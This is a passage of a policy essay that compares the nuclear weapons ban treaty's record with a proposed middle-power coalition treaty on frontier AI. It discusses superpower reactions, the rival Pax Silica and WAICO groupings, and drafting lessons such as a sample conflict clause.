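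Ireland made a related argument after the 2026 conference, speaking for the New Agenda Coalition, a group that also includes Brazil, Egypt, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa. The group said it had expected more flexibility from the nuclear-weapon states, because many states without such weapons had been quite flexible themselves. The group was describing its own side's behaviour, but the claim fits what happened to the draft, from which the nuclear powers removed much of what the others wanted. Four of the coalition's six members are parties to the ban, Brazil has signed but not ratified it, and Egypt has done neither, so the complaint is not confined to ban supporters.

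Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, who has a less direct stake in the dispute, told a press conference in May that the nuclear powers were wrong to assume they could count on others to keep honouring non-proliferation if they did not pursue disarmament themselves.

Campaigners put it more bluntly. Reaching Critical Will's *NPT Preparatory Committee concludes without adopting recommendations* blamed the nuclear-armed states and some of their allies for the failure of the last preparatory meeting before the 2026 conference, saying they refused to meet their obligation to disarm. ICAN agrees with the ban's critics that it creates pressure, which is what they dislike about it. According to PeaceLink, Parke said that the work of the ban's members in New York increased the pressure on nuclear states and their allies. ICAN and Harries seem to agree on what the ban is meant to do but disagree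 about whether it would lead to disarmament or a one-sided concession.

Austria's reply is strongest against the claim that the ban started the quarrel, because the failure to disarm came first. It is weaker against the claim that the ban made the quarrel worse, because a government can have a legal duty to pursue disarmament, and a good complaint about others who don't, and still choose a method that makes them less cooperative. The supporters' best evidence that the ban did not make the quarrel worse is that the nuclear powers were prepared to accept texts mentioning it in 2022, and said in 2026 that they were prepared to do so.

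### The ban's first review conference

The ban's parties held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. The treaty had 75 parties by then, one more than in March. Another 26 states had signed without ratifying, and 46 came as observers, bringing participation to almost 150 of the UN's 193 members. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away.

Campaigners point out that the 101 parties and signatories are a majority of the world's countries. But only the 75 parties are fully bound, and 122 states voted for the text in 2017. In the EU, only Austria, Ireland and Malta have joined. Most of the other parties are in Africa, Latin America, Southeast Asia and the Pacific. They include the Philippines, which has a defence treaty with the United States, so membership doesn't follow alliances exactly.

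The conference adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). The conference's main practical result was a UN-managed programme to match communities harmed by nuclear explosions with governments and organizations that offer help. There have been more than 2,000 nuclear test explosions since 1945, so many communities could qualify. The parties put off creating an international trust fund and set up a committee to work towards one.

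The declaration warned about the use of AI in nuclear command systems and called on the nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. In May, the NPT's members had been unable to keep similar wording in their own draft. Rauf says Russia had opposed the wording. The ban's parties found it easier to agree because no nuclear-armed state took part, and for the same reason their agreement changed no country's command systems.

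The conference did not try to replace the NPT, and its participants affirmed that the two treaties complement each other. Do Hung Viet, who had presided over the failed NPT conference in May, spoke for Vietnam, which is a party to both treaties. He urged the others to promote the ban through regular dialogue, VietnamPlus reported. France and the United States had earlier accepted a president from a state that belongs to the ban, and the French delegation thanked him warmly when the NPT conference ended. At least among diplomats, belonging to the ban has not disqualified a state from such a role.

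Positions on deterrence remain far apart. The ban's parties called deterrence a mistaken idea that endangers everyone and said that states must immediately stop relying on nuclear weapons. According to Jiji, they also promised to strengthen constructive dialogue with the nuclear powers and other outsiders. The nuclear-armed states, Japan and every NATO member were absent, so that dialogue could hardly take place at the meeting.

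The ban treaty's parties will meet again in New York in late November 2028, with Indonesia presiding. NPT members will also begin preparing that year for their next review conference, in 2031. If a few NATO members return as observers to the ban treaty's meeting, as they did in 2022, that will be better evidence that the divide is narrowing than a few more ratifications, because most of the states likely to ratify already agree with the ban.

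## How far the nuclear record applies to AI

Nine years of nuclear diplomacy have produced little evidence that the ban damaged the NPT, but supporters of an AI coalition treaty can't take reassurance from this because the two cases differ in several ways. The biggest difference is that AI has no equivalent of the NPT.

### What the NPT's counterpart would be

States accepted the NPT, which left nuclear weapons to five countries, because they feared their uncontrolled spread, according to *The NPT and the TPNW*, an analysis by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. The treaty has nearly every state as a member, binding promises, and inspections. No AI arrangement has more than one of these three features.

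| Arrangement | Are the superpowers in it? | How it falls short of the NPT |
|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Both may take part | Creates no obligations |
| OECD principles on AI | Both, through the G20's endorsement | Voluntary |
| US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | Both, and nobody else | Exchanges views and incident reports, with no agreed limits |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | China only | 29 founding countries, and the United States leads a rival grouping |
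| Council of Europe convention | The United States signed but has not ratified | Binding, but not yet in force |

An adviser wrote in The Indian Express that the international layer of AI governance "supplies vocabulary without obligation". The nearest thing to an NPT for AI is the institution proposed in the September call, which would also "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). Britain's prime minister has promised to lead work on a global agreement, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026), but there is no text yet.

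Most of the legal case against the nuclear ban therefore does not apply to AI. A coalition could not put its treaty above an older one with more members, or weaken an inspection standard, because AI has neither. The political objection still applies, but critics of an AI coalition would be defending the prospect of a treaty rather than an existing one, as critics of the nuclear ban were, and they have no record of review conferences to draw on.

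### Whether young arrangements break more easily

Critics could reply that the few existing AI arrangements need more protection because they are new and informal, though no named critic has argued this in detail. A government that wants to leave the NPT must give three months' notice and explain its reasons to the UN Security Council. Either superpower could end the AI dialogue by not scheduling the next meeting, and could drop the two leaders' unwritten understanding on military AI even more easily.

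The dialogue is also vague. The Tribune compares the dialogue's incident channel with the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. The hotline worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like, but the United States and China have no shared definition of an AI incident. If they disagree about when to use the channel, they may stop trusting it.

The dialogue has survived one serious test. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China threatened countermeasures, but three days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and, by the Chinese account in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, pledged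 more cooperation on AI. Most coalition treaties would provoke either government less than the chip controls provoked Beijing. But both leaders had a trade truce to protect, and they might not try as hard to keep talking after a quarrel over a treaty.

An informal channel is also easier to restart than a treaty is to renegotiate. On the illustrative scale used earlier, where an incident channel was worth 3 units and a coalition treaty 5, a treaty that raised the chance of losing the channel by 20 percentage points would reduce the channel's expected value by only 0.6 units. To show that the risk to a fragile dialogue outweighs the treaty's benefits, critics have to count the larger agreement that the dialogue might lead to and estimate how likely that agreement is.

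### A coalition treaty older than the NPT

If AI diplomacy is at the stage nuclear diplomacy had reached when the superpowers set up their hotline in 1963, the 1960s are a better guide to timing than 2017, when the nuclear ban treaty was adopted. In February 1967, Latin American states opened for signature the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which banned nuclear weapons from their region. Neither superpower was a party. Six months later, the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in July 1968. Its Article VII protects the right of groups of states to make regional treaties of this kind. All five recognized nuclear powers later ratified a protocol to the Tlatelolco treaty, promising not to use nuclear weapons against its members.

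The Latin American states' early treaty without the superpowers did not prevent an inclusive one, and the superpowers eventually accepted obligations under the early treaty. This is only one case, and a favourable one, because the two superpowers already wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and the Latin American states mainly restrained themselves. An AI coalition could cite this precedent if it restrained its own members in the same way, for example by capping their training runs, but not if it imposed sanctions on American companies.

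### The missing promise

Supporters of the nuclear ban could say that they were holding the nuclear powers to Article VI. According to Müller and Wunderlich, non-nuclear states would not have accepted the NPT without that article, and many agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely in 1995 in return for more specific disarmament pledges. In 2005 the Bush administration, backed by Russia and France, refused to honour past commitments because "another government" had made them.

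The superpowers have made no comparable promise on AI. Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026) reports that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, speaking at the Security Council in September, rejected centralized international control, and that Trump said the same month that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Supporters of a coalition treaty therefore cannot present it as carrying out a duty that the superpowers have already accepted. They also have not waited almost fifty years, so a critic who asks them to give the new dialogue a chance has a better case than the nuclear powers had in 2017.

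On the other hand, no middle power has yet promised not to build superintelligence. Most of the countries that wrote the nuclear ban had renounced nuclear weapons decades earlier, so they had little left to trade. A promise not to build superintelligence would be worth little to the United States today, because no middle power is close to building it. It would be worth much more if the superpowers ever agreed to halt, since a country outside the halt could eventually catch up. A coalition could offer its members' restraint in exchange for the superpowers' own.

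### More leverage and more to lose

Most members gave up little by joining the ban, because the NPT already forbade them to have nuclear weapons. A coalition treaty on AI could have real economic effects. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines used to print the most advanced chips, South Korean firms make much of the memory that AI processors need, and the EU, Japan and India are large markets. If the ban did little damage because it had little power over anyone, its record does not show that a more powerful treaty would be harmless. A more powerful treaty could also be more useful.

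Joining an AI treaty could be riskier for Kazakhstan than joining the nuclear ban was. It had sent its last Soviet warheads back to Russia in 1995, so ratifying the ban in 2019 required no further disarmament. On AI, it has endorsed the September call, joined the US-led supply-chain grouping Pax Silica and become a founding member of China's World AI Cooperation Organization. According to The Korea Times' *As US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026), its government has also signed a deal worth up to $10 billion, involving the American chip company Nvidia, to build a "data center valley", and Chinese investment in the country has reached a record. A treaty that barred untested American or Chinese models could put these projects at risk. Governments in this position will probably ask for weak rules or stay out.

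Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, is more sceptical. He argues that middle powers have "no leverage and no technocratic edge" because their governments care less and know less about AI than those they want to constrain. He probably understates their leverage, since some middle powers have important chip suppliers, though few governments would risk using these against Washington. His point about expertise has a nuclear parallel. Müller and Wunderlich explain that once the ban's supporters decided to negotiate without the nuclear powers, they had to settle for a simple prohibition, since a detailed technical convention would have required those powers' knowledge. A coalition without frontier laboratories would have similar trouble writing detailed rules for testing or monitoring those laboratories.

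The nuclear dispute over uneven pressure does apply to AI. Müller and Wunderlich note that campaigners try to shame companies that finance nuclear weapons and to win over city councils, and that the campaigners' lists contain hardly any Russian or Chinese names. Market-access rules on AI would mostly affect American companies, because they run their models on their own servers and sell access that can be cut off. Many Chinese models are open-weight, so users who have downloaded them can keep running them whatever the developer does. The United States could reasonably complain that the treaty favoured China, even if the drafters treated every country alike.

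### Months instead of decades

No nuclear-armed state has joined the nuclear ban treaty since it was adopted in 2017, but the superpowers are likely to be less immovable on AI. The nuclear powers' refusal rests on decades-old military doctrines, whereas American policy on AI treaties changed when a new administration took office, within months of the United States signing the Council of Europe convention. A serious accident could change it again.

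Fast progress also makes an AI treaty harder to write. Nuclear warheads changed little between the start of drafting on the ban and its entry into force. Leicht argues that governments negotiating on AI will keep changing their minds about which risks matter, so early compromises will not last. His example is the EU's AI Act, which began as technical market regulation and almost failed when AI became a prominent political issue. He recommends preparing narrow, separable proposals that leaders can adopt in a crisis. A coalition treaty could contain such proposals, though he would put little effort into the treaty itself.

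Early damage matters more when time is short, so the drafters of an AI treaty have a stronger reason to avoid the kind of disputes that the wording of the nuclear ban treaty caused. Most of those disputes were foreseeable.

### Drafting lessons from the ban

**An AI treaty's conflict clause should cover later agreements.** Article 18 of the *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* deals only with "existing international agreements" because its drafters were concerned with the NPT. For an AI coalition, the agreement that matters most has yet to be written. The wording should also be plain. Singapore, the only state to abstain in the vote on the ban, called Article 18 "ambiguous", and *The Relationship of the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* is an essay devoted to rebutting that charge. A test of whether a state can comply with both treaties would leave less to argue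 about than a test of whether their obligations are "consistent".

**No member should be able to lower a standard it has already accepted.** Giorgou says the nuclear ban's negotiators wanted safeguards that would not undermine the existing inspection system or subordinate the new treaty to other instruments. They protected the safeguards each state had already accepted, but left the cutoff date unclear. An AI treaty could avoid this doubt by protecting the testing and reporting duties that bind a state on the day it joins and any it accepts later. On its own, that rule might discourage governments from adopting strict laws before joining, because they could not relax them afterwards. A common minimum for every member would reduce this problem.

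The minimum will probably be too low at first. Müller and Wunderlich report that the ban's negotiators, short of time and facing stubborn resistance from some states, chose the weaker options on verification and withdrawal, which dismayed Switzerland and Sweden. Müller and Wunderlich think the ban should have committed its parties to negotiate stronger verification later. Drafters of an AI treaty could set a date for such talks and put technical thresholds in an annex that members can update without ratifying the whole treaty again.

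**Outsiders should be able to observe and join.** The nuclear ban treaty does this fairly well. Article 8 requires its parties to invite other states to meetings as observers, and any state may join. This openness has not brought any nuclear-armed state to the meetings, but it does weaken the complaint that the treaty is a closed club. Global Times' *What can China-US cooperation contribute to the exploration of AI governance* (2026), a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, warns that regional AI rules must not become "closed systems". That complaint would be harder to make about an AI treaty whose meetings China could attend.

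Article 9 of the nuclear ban treaty makes observers share the cost of its meetings. An AI treaty could waive this charge, since charging reluctant governments is a poor way to encourage them. It could also add a separate protocol on incident reporting, modeled on the protocols to the Treaty of Tlatelolco, so that a superpower could accept one useful duty without endorsing the rest of the treaty.

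**Withdrawal terms should make it easy to move to a better treaty.** A long notice period, such as the twelve months in the nuclear ban treaty, makes it harder for a superpower to lure members away with chips or investment, but it also delays members that want to join a stronger agreement. Drafters could keep the twelve months for ordinary departures and let a state leave at once if it joins an inclusive treaty whose duties are at least as strict.

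### A sample conflict clause

A clause along these lines would put the first lesson into practice:

> If a party cannot comply with both this treaty and a later agreement on advanced AI that is open to all states and binds both the United States and China, the later agreement prevails, including in relations with parties to this treaty that have not joined the later agreement.

The sample clause would answer the objection that a coalition treaty would legally obstruct a later merger. In the earlier example, five of forty coalition states refused to join an agreement with both superpowers. Under the clause, the other thirty-five would no longer owe those five any duties that conflicted with the new agreement, because all forty would have consented to this in advance.

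The clause would leave the coalition's stricter limits in force. If the coalition capped training runs at 10<sup>24</sup> operations and the inclusive agreement capped them at 10<sup>25</sup>, a member could obey both by staying under the lower limit. But if the coalition required trade sanctions on anyone above its own cap, and the inclusive agreement guaranteed market access to states that respected the higher one, a member could not comply with both and would have to drop the sanctions. A superpower that joined the coalition could not use the clause to escape the coalition's limits merely because the inclusive agreement permitted larger runs, a loophole that existed in the nuclear ban's first draft.

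The clause creates its own loophole, because the superpowers could disable the coalition's sanctions by writing a weak agreement that is open to everyone and guarantees market access. The drafters could require two-thirds of the coalition's members to confirm that a later agreement qualifies, but then a superpower could not be sure that its agreement would prevail.

The clause also would not help with agreements between two governments. Canada would still face the same dilemma over a confidential American incident report, because its agreement with the United States is not open to all states. The Super Intelligence Dialogue would not qualify under the clause either.

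A well-written conflict clause would also do little about the superpowers' other objections. The United States opposed the nuclear ban because it forbade weapons that American alliances depend on, and a better Article 18 would not have changed that. An American government that objected to foreign limits on its AI companies would object just as much if the treaty had such a clause.

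## The claim that a coalition treaty would antagonize the United States and China

Critics who say a coalition treaty would antagonize the superpowers may mean that the United States or China would punish countries for joining, that neither would ever accept a text written by others, or that the treaty would disrupt talks between the two governments. One of these could happen without the others. Washington could punish Canada for joining and keep talking to Beijing as before, or it could ignore the treaty for ten years and then join. The best evidence about punishment comes from a 2026 dispute over two groups of countries, one led by each superpower.

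### Pax Silica and China's AI organization

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from raw materials to semiconductors, according to Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China*. Its declaration is not binding. Members can share in investment projects, and Washington hopes they will adopt export controls and depend less on US adversaries for minerals, chips and models. Japan, Australia and South Korea belong to it, and the EU joined in June 2026. That month 35 governments also signed a looser statement on "AI opportunity". It covers research, start-ups and "pro-innovation regulation", according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the AI Opportunity Partnership*.

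China's counterpart is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in 2025, and 29 governments signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. A month later it had 38 signatories, according to South China Morning Post figures cited in ChinaTechNews' *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026). Its stated purpose is cooperation and global governance, but much of what China offers alongside it is practical help. Global Times lists 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries.

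Kazakhstan joined both groups within three weeks. On 14 August Reuters reported that the US State Department had drafted a letter telling the 35 signatories of the June statement to choose between the groups (Jerusalem Post, 2026). Officials wrote in the draft that signing the Pax Silica declaration "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft did not mention China, but an American official told Reuters that it was meant to make clear that "you can't have it both ways".

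The officials' words could also cover a coalition treaty on AI, although they were aimed at something else. A duty to test models before release would hardly duplicate a supply chain pact, but it might conflict with U.S. expectations, since American officials who ask for pro-innovation regulation usually want few binding duties on companies. A treaty that required Japan and South Korea to withhold chip components from the United States would contradict Pax Silica outright.

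So far Washington has tolerated partners with their own views on AI rules. The EU entered Pax Silica with its AI Act in force. It sent a delegation to Washington to plan a technology dialogue, and a European official insisted that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation", according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). Singapore endorsed the Finnish and Norwegian leaders' call for control of frontier AI in September. In November it was one of only ten participants, including the United States, to sign Pax Silica's San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive technologies. The September call binds nobody, so Singapore's case is weak evidence of how Washington would react to a treaty with sanctions, but the EU's law does bind American companies.

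### What became of the letter

The State Department may never have sent the draft. It was undated, the department would not discuss what it called leaked documents, and officials could still change the text, according to IntelliNews' *Washington may force Kazakhstan to choose between competing US, China AI alliances*. No later report has confirmed that the department sent it.

Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan were the countries most affected. Four days after the Reuters report, the Kazakh and Chinese academies of sciences agreed to build an AI research platform together. Uzbekistan had joined WAICO, and a presidential aide, Bobur Khodjaev, said on 24 August that American companies had the most advanced chips and models, that Chinese open-source models were much cheaper, and that his country wanted both. Eurasianet's *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026)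 concluded that neither government was inclined to comply with the American pressure.

Kazakhstan does not seem to have been penalized for joining both the American and Chinese initiatives. The Times of Central Asia reported that it remained in Pax Silica, and in late October RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* (2026) still counted it in both groups. It did not sign the San Francisco Declaration, but neither did most of the other participants, so its absence does not show that it was penalized. Kazakhstan may also be a special case because it has minerals that the United States wants. A country with less to sell might have been pressured.

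Fear of punishment may have influenced other countries' choices. Science and Technology Daily's *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026) cites a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, which found that many middle powers are joining everything instead of taking sides. The newspaper is run by the Chinese state and has an obvious interest in promoting that finding, which does not fit well with RUSI's count that only one of Pax Silica's 25 signatories, Kazakhstan, also belongs to WAICO. Some of the other 24 probably had no wish to join a Chinese organization, and others may have stayed out to avoid trouble, though governments seldom admit to that.

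### The letter about the nuclear ban

Washington had tried something similar in October 2020, when the nuclear ban treaty had 47 of the 50 ratifications it needed. In a letter obtained by the Associated Press, it told governments that had ratified the treaty that they had a sovereign right to join but had "made a strategic error" and should withdraw. It also claimed that the five recognized nuclear powers and NATO stood united against the treaty's possible repercussions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. urges countries to withdraw from U.N. treaty banning nuclear weapons*.

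No state is known to have withdrawn. The treaty got its fiftieth ratification on 24 October, within days of the report. The Philippines, a US treaty ally, ratified it the following February. Beatrice Fihn, then the head of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, took the letter as a sign of panic and pointed out that it asked parties to break the treaty, which obliges them to encourage others to join.

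The letter could have deterred governments that had not yet ratified, even if it did not sway any that had. The ban gained 47 parties in its first three years, about 15 a year, and 28 in the six years after the letter, fewer than five a year. This slowdown would fit with American pressure having worked, but also with the keenest states having joined first, as they do with most treaties, and campaigners having pushed governments to reach fifty parties by a set date.

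The passages of the 2020 letter that the Associated Press quoted contain no penalty, while the 2026 draft threatened exclusion from a group with investment projects to share. That threat is mild compared with what the United States could do, as it showed in June 2026 when it ordered Anthropic to cut foreigners off from its best models. China can also punish countries, and used its near-monopoly of some critical minerals to retaliate against American tariffs. The middle powers that refused to withdraw their ratifications in 2020 were not being asked to give up access to chips.

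### The proposal most likely to provoke

The 2025 proposal for a middle-power ban on superintelligence would give the superpowers the most reason to retaliate. It starts from the position of a country that cannot win an AI race or persuade the leaders to stop. Such a country may fall back on what the proposal calls the "Vassal's Wager", siding with one superpower in the hope that the winner will respect its sovereignty afterwards. The proposal argues that this is a bad bet because the winner might not be generous and might also lose control of its AI, which could kill everyone. It concludes that middle powers should band together to deter anybody, including their own allies, from building superintelligence.

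Members would take no action against non-members until the agreement met its 20% thresholds for GDP and population. The delay is partly meant to keep a small coalition from antagonizing countries it could not influence. Once the thresholds were met, members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of their AI services.

Heavier penalties would depend on how far an outsider took dangerous research without agreed verification. The coalition would first tighten its export controls, then impose targeted sanctions, then impose a broad embargo, and finally cut the country off economically. It would treat the most dangerous research as an imminent threat comparable to an armed attack, and members could claim a right of self-defence against it. The treaty would tie each countermeasure to a red line in advance, so outsiders would know what to expect. All members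 would act at the same time, so any retaliation would fall on the whole coalition.

The researchers hope that the pressure would eventually reverse the superpowers' incentives. Each could badly weaken the other by joining the coalition first. Staying outside would become more damaging as membership grew, and whichever superpower held out longest would be isolated.

Supporters of a coalition treaty cite the Chemical Weapons Convention and the NPT as precedents for trade restrictions on outsiders. The chemical convention bars its members from trading certain chemicals with non-members, and American chemical companies lobbied the Senate for ratification in 1997 partly to avoid losing that trade. The restriction therefore helped bring in a superpower. However, the United States had helped write the convention and presidents of both parties had supported it, so the trade rules put pressure on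 a country that was already inclined to join. The superpowers also supported the NPT's export rules from the beginning.

The self-defence clause would probably alarm Washington and Beijing, yet hardly anyone would find it credible. The UN Charter recognizes a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers dispute whether a state may act before an attack, and laboratory research is far from being one. States cannot widen that right by treaty against countries that have not agreed to it, and both superpowers can veto any Security Council resolution that would authorize force. A middle power that acted on the clause anyway would be attacking a nuclear-armed state.

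Timing is also a problem, as the researchers acknowledge. A superpower that believes superintelligence is close may accept enormous temporary losses in return for total victory, so even complete isolation might not stop it. Economic penalties therefore have to start early, when few governments are frightened enough to accept the retaliation, which makes the 20% thresholds hard to reach.

Supporters see antagonism as part of the plan, which works only if it hurts the superpowers. If they are right that the race is likely to end in catastrophe and that neither leader will stop on its own, the lost goodwill matters little by comparison, and the inclusive agreement that the treaty might spoil was already unlikely. A government that puts the danger at one in a thousand will see the same plan as a needless trade war.

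### Treaties that bind only their members

Most possible treaties would provoke much less, because they would put less of the burden on outsiders.

| What members agree to do | Who bears most of the cost | What the superpowers did in the nearest comparable case |
|---|---|---|
| Limit their own training runs and report their own incidents | The members | The United States and China ratified a protocol to the Latin American treaty against nuclear weapons |
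| Admit only tested models to their markets | American companies | Washington criticized the EU's AI rules but accepted the EU into Pax Silica |
| Withhold chips and equipment from outsiders | Any superpower outside | China restricted mineral exports in reply to American tariffs |
| Claim a right of self-defence against dangerous research | Any superpower outside | No comparable case |

Even the mildest treaty could affect an American company. Google DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory, has its headquarters in London, so a British limit on training runs would apply to it, although Google could do the training in an American data centre. The US government might object, but Britain would be regulating activity within its own borders, which every government claims a right to do.

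A treaty that binds only its members gives up the pressure meant to make other countries join. It would have to attract them by working well, or because its members control something they want. Drafters could also start with such a treaty and leave penalties for non-members to a later protocol, but the US government might well suspect that the penalties were the real purpose, particularly if campaigners said so.

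### Whether a superpower would join a text it did not write

Powerful states sometimes join treaties that others wrote, though critics are right that they like to write their own rules. European governments wrote most of the 1886 Berne Convention on copyright. The United States stayed out for a century and in the 1950s supported a less demanding alternative. It joined in 1989, when its film, music and software companies wanted better protection abroad. China had no part in negotiating the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and denounced it for years as discriminatory, but joined in 1992.

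Both powers gained something by joining. Berne protected American exports, and the NPT recognized China as one of five countries entitled to keep nuclear weapons for the time being. A coalition treaty that limited AI development would give a superpower no such privilege unless the drafters added one, which other members would resent. Both powers also took a long time to join, 24 years in the case of China and the NPT. If China took that long to join a treaty on superintelligence, it would probably be too late.

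A country that helps draft a treaty may still not join it. The United States helped write the nuclear test ban and the Council of Europe's AI convention and has ratified neither. Leicht identifies a more basic obstacle in verification, which would require outsiders to see the most confidential parts of a laboratory, including a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) and its training process. Both superpowers have begun to guard these closely. An American administration that will not let foreign inspectors into a laboratory will refuse them no matter who wrote the treaty.

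The two governments also object to different things. The Trump administration rejects centralized international control, but not all international commitments. Pax Silica's members affirmed in San Francisco that they would cooperate in enforcing their own policies on sensitive technologies, and one of five proposed working groups would deal with "pro-innovation policy frameworks", according to Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). Washington accepts common rules when they protect its technological lead, so it would probably see a treaty that slows American companies as an attack on that lead.

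China has officially preferred to work through the United Nations. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in 2023, supported talks within the UN framework about an international institution for AI. China also has a doctrine of digital sovereignty. In a position paper for a UN meeting on cyber security in July 2026, it stated that all countries have the right to choose their own path in developing digital technology. After the San Francisco Declaration, China's Foreign Ministry repeated that AI is a common asset of humanity and that nobody should form exclusive blocs around it, Science and Technology Daily reported.

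These positions give Beijing a ready complaint about any treaty that a few rich countries draft outside the UN. The complaint would be awkward, though, because China itself founded WAICO outside the UN, with 29 signatories, and digital sovereignty would protect a coalition's right to regulate AI at home as much as China's right to develop it. China would also find it hard to dismiss a treaty as an exclusive bloc if any state could join and developing countries helped write it. But it could easily cite digital sovereignty to reject penalties on Chinese laboratories.

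### The superpowers' own talks

Nobody has argued in detail that a coalition treaty would disturb the talks between Washington and Beijing, so this section reconstructs the argument. The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that the two governments announced in September 2026 is about AI in general, since Trump signed an executive order renaming artificial intelligence "super intelligence", as The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains* notes. The dialogue grew out of trade negotiations. Just before the announcement, Chinese and American teams discussed AI during consultations on economic and trade issues, and the Chinese side called the exchanges candid and constructive, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

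Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the dialogue in November as a way to protect both countries from AI's risks and prevent misunderstandings. He also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, he expected them to take the dialogue further in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi were about to hold their third meeting of the year.

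They met on 19 November and reached the understanding on military AI that Bessent later described. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi had urged the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, as Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) noted. It is unclear whether the dialogue has met separately from the leaders' summit. Neither government has said that it would discuss limits on developing AI.

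A coalition treaty could disturb these talks by hurting one side more than the other. Market-access rules would probably do this, because they affect American companies most. If China then praised the treaty, Washington might suspect Beijing of encouraging it. The superintelligence proposal would deliberately create a stronger version of this suspicion. It is meant to show each superpower that the other could gain by joining first, and two governments in that position have less reason to trust each other with reports of their accidents.

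A coalition treaty that threatened both superpowers equally might also give them a common grievance and lead them to talk to each other more, largely about how to resist it. In 2018, the five recognized nuclear powers issued a joint statement against the treaty banning nuclear weapons, despite their many disagreements.

The United States and China have kept talking despite provoking each other in ways that make a middle-power treaty look minor. Reuters published the draft letter about choosing sides five weeks before the September talks. On 15 November, four days before the Shenzhen summit, the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, which the Financial Times described as an effort to protect AI supply chains from China. Washington tightened its chip restrictions the next day. If the dialogue ends, a trade dispute is a more plausible cause than a treaty between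 Canada and Norway, since trade negotiators started the dialogue.

This doesn't show that the talks could withstand any disruption. The two leaders gave up very little in the AI commitments they made in Shenzhen. Talks about limiting training runs would be easier to disrupt, because each side would have to give something up and would be looking for reasons not to.

### Losing Washington's goodwill

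Leicht warned that a middle power "really does not want to be outside the USG's good graces", because it could lose free access to American computing power and models. He was writing about countries that follow a process led by China, but he also worries about initiatives that middle powers lead themselves. The superpowers might see these as a ploy to catch up and an attack on their own leadership, and try to defeat them.

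That suspicion would be reasonable if the same countries were restricting American laboratories while pooling money and chips to build a rival model. It would be much harder to justify if the coalition accepted limits on its own training runs.

Supporters can reply that Washington's goodwill was already unreliable. The order that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's models came when no coalition treaty existed, and the EU responded by stressing its digital sovereignty, according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026). The political scientist Ian Bremmer, in GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world’s AI alliances?* (2026), doubts that governments should rely on Trump's policies, which may not last. Leicht himself observes that the United States now refuses even minor concessions to allies that help it. If loyalty to the United States brings allies so little, they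 have less to lose by joining a treaty that might antagonize it.

The reply shows that staying out of a treaty doesn't guarantee good treatment, but not that joining is safe. An ally that has lost access to two models for a few weeks can still lose its supply of chips.

Joint action could reduce each member's exposure, which was part of Carney's argument at Davos. Suppose a superpower is willing to punish at most four countries, and each one punished would lose 100 units. If a coalition of twenty shared the total loss of 400, each member would lose 20, compared with 100 in a coalition of four. Punishing all twenty might do the superpower too much harm, especially if the coalition includes Japan and South Korea, which Pax Silica needs for its chip supply.

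The calculation holds only if members share the losses. Otherwise, the superpower would target the four most vulnerable members, and the other sixteen would have good reason to do nothing beyond expressing concern. Under the superintelligence proposal, all members impose penalties together, which spreads the blame but does not compensate anyone. A coalition would need a fund, or a promise to replace lost supplies. The EU has partly done this with a law that took effect in 2023 and allows it to retaliate as a whole when another country uses economic pressure against one of its members. It adopted the law after China blocked trade with Lithuania, which had let Taiwan open an office in Vilnius.

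## The claim that a coalition treaty would drain attention from inclusive forums

Even a coalition treaty that provoked nobody could do harm by taking diplomats away from more useful work. Few diplomats work on AI, and negotiating a text without the United States and China would leave them less time for inclusive forums, meaning those that both superpowers are entitled to join. Nobody has laid out this argument step by step, but it requires that governments cannot find more negotiators quickly, that the treaty and the inclusive talks need the same officials, and that the inclusive talks are likely to produce something if those officials give them their full attention.

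All three have to hold. A ministry that can hire another negotiator, for example, doesn't have to neglect the UN.

### Who would be stretched

It is reasonable to treat negotiating capacity as fixed for the first year or two, because ministries set their budgets in advance and it takes time to train people who understand both treaties and AI. According to Chatham House, people in the diplomatic channels that would have to negotiate AI agreements remain largely unaware of AI's implications, so qualified negotiators are scarcer than diplomats in general.

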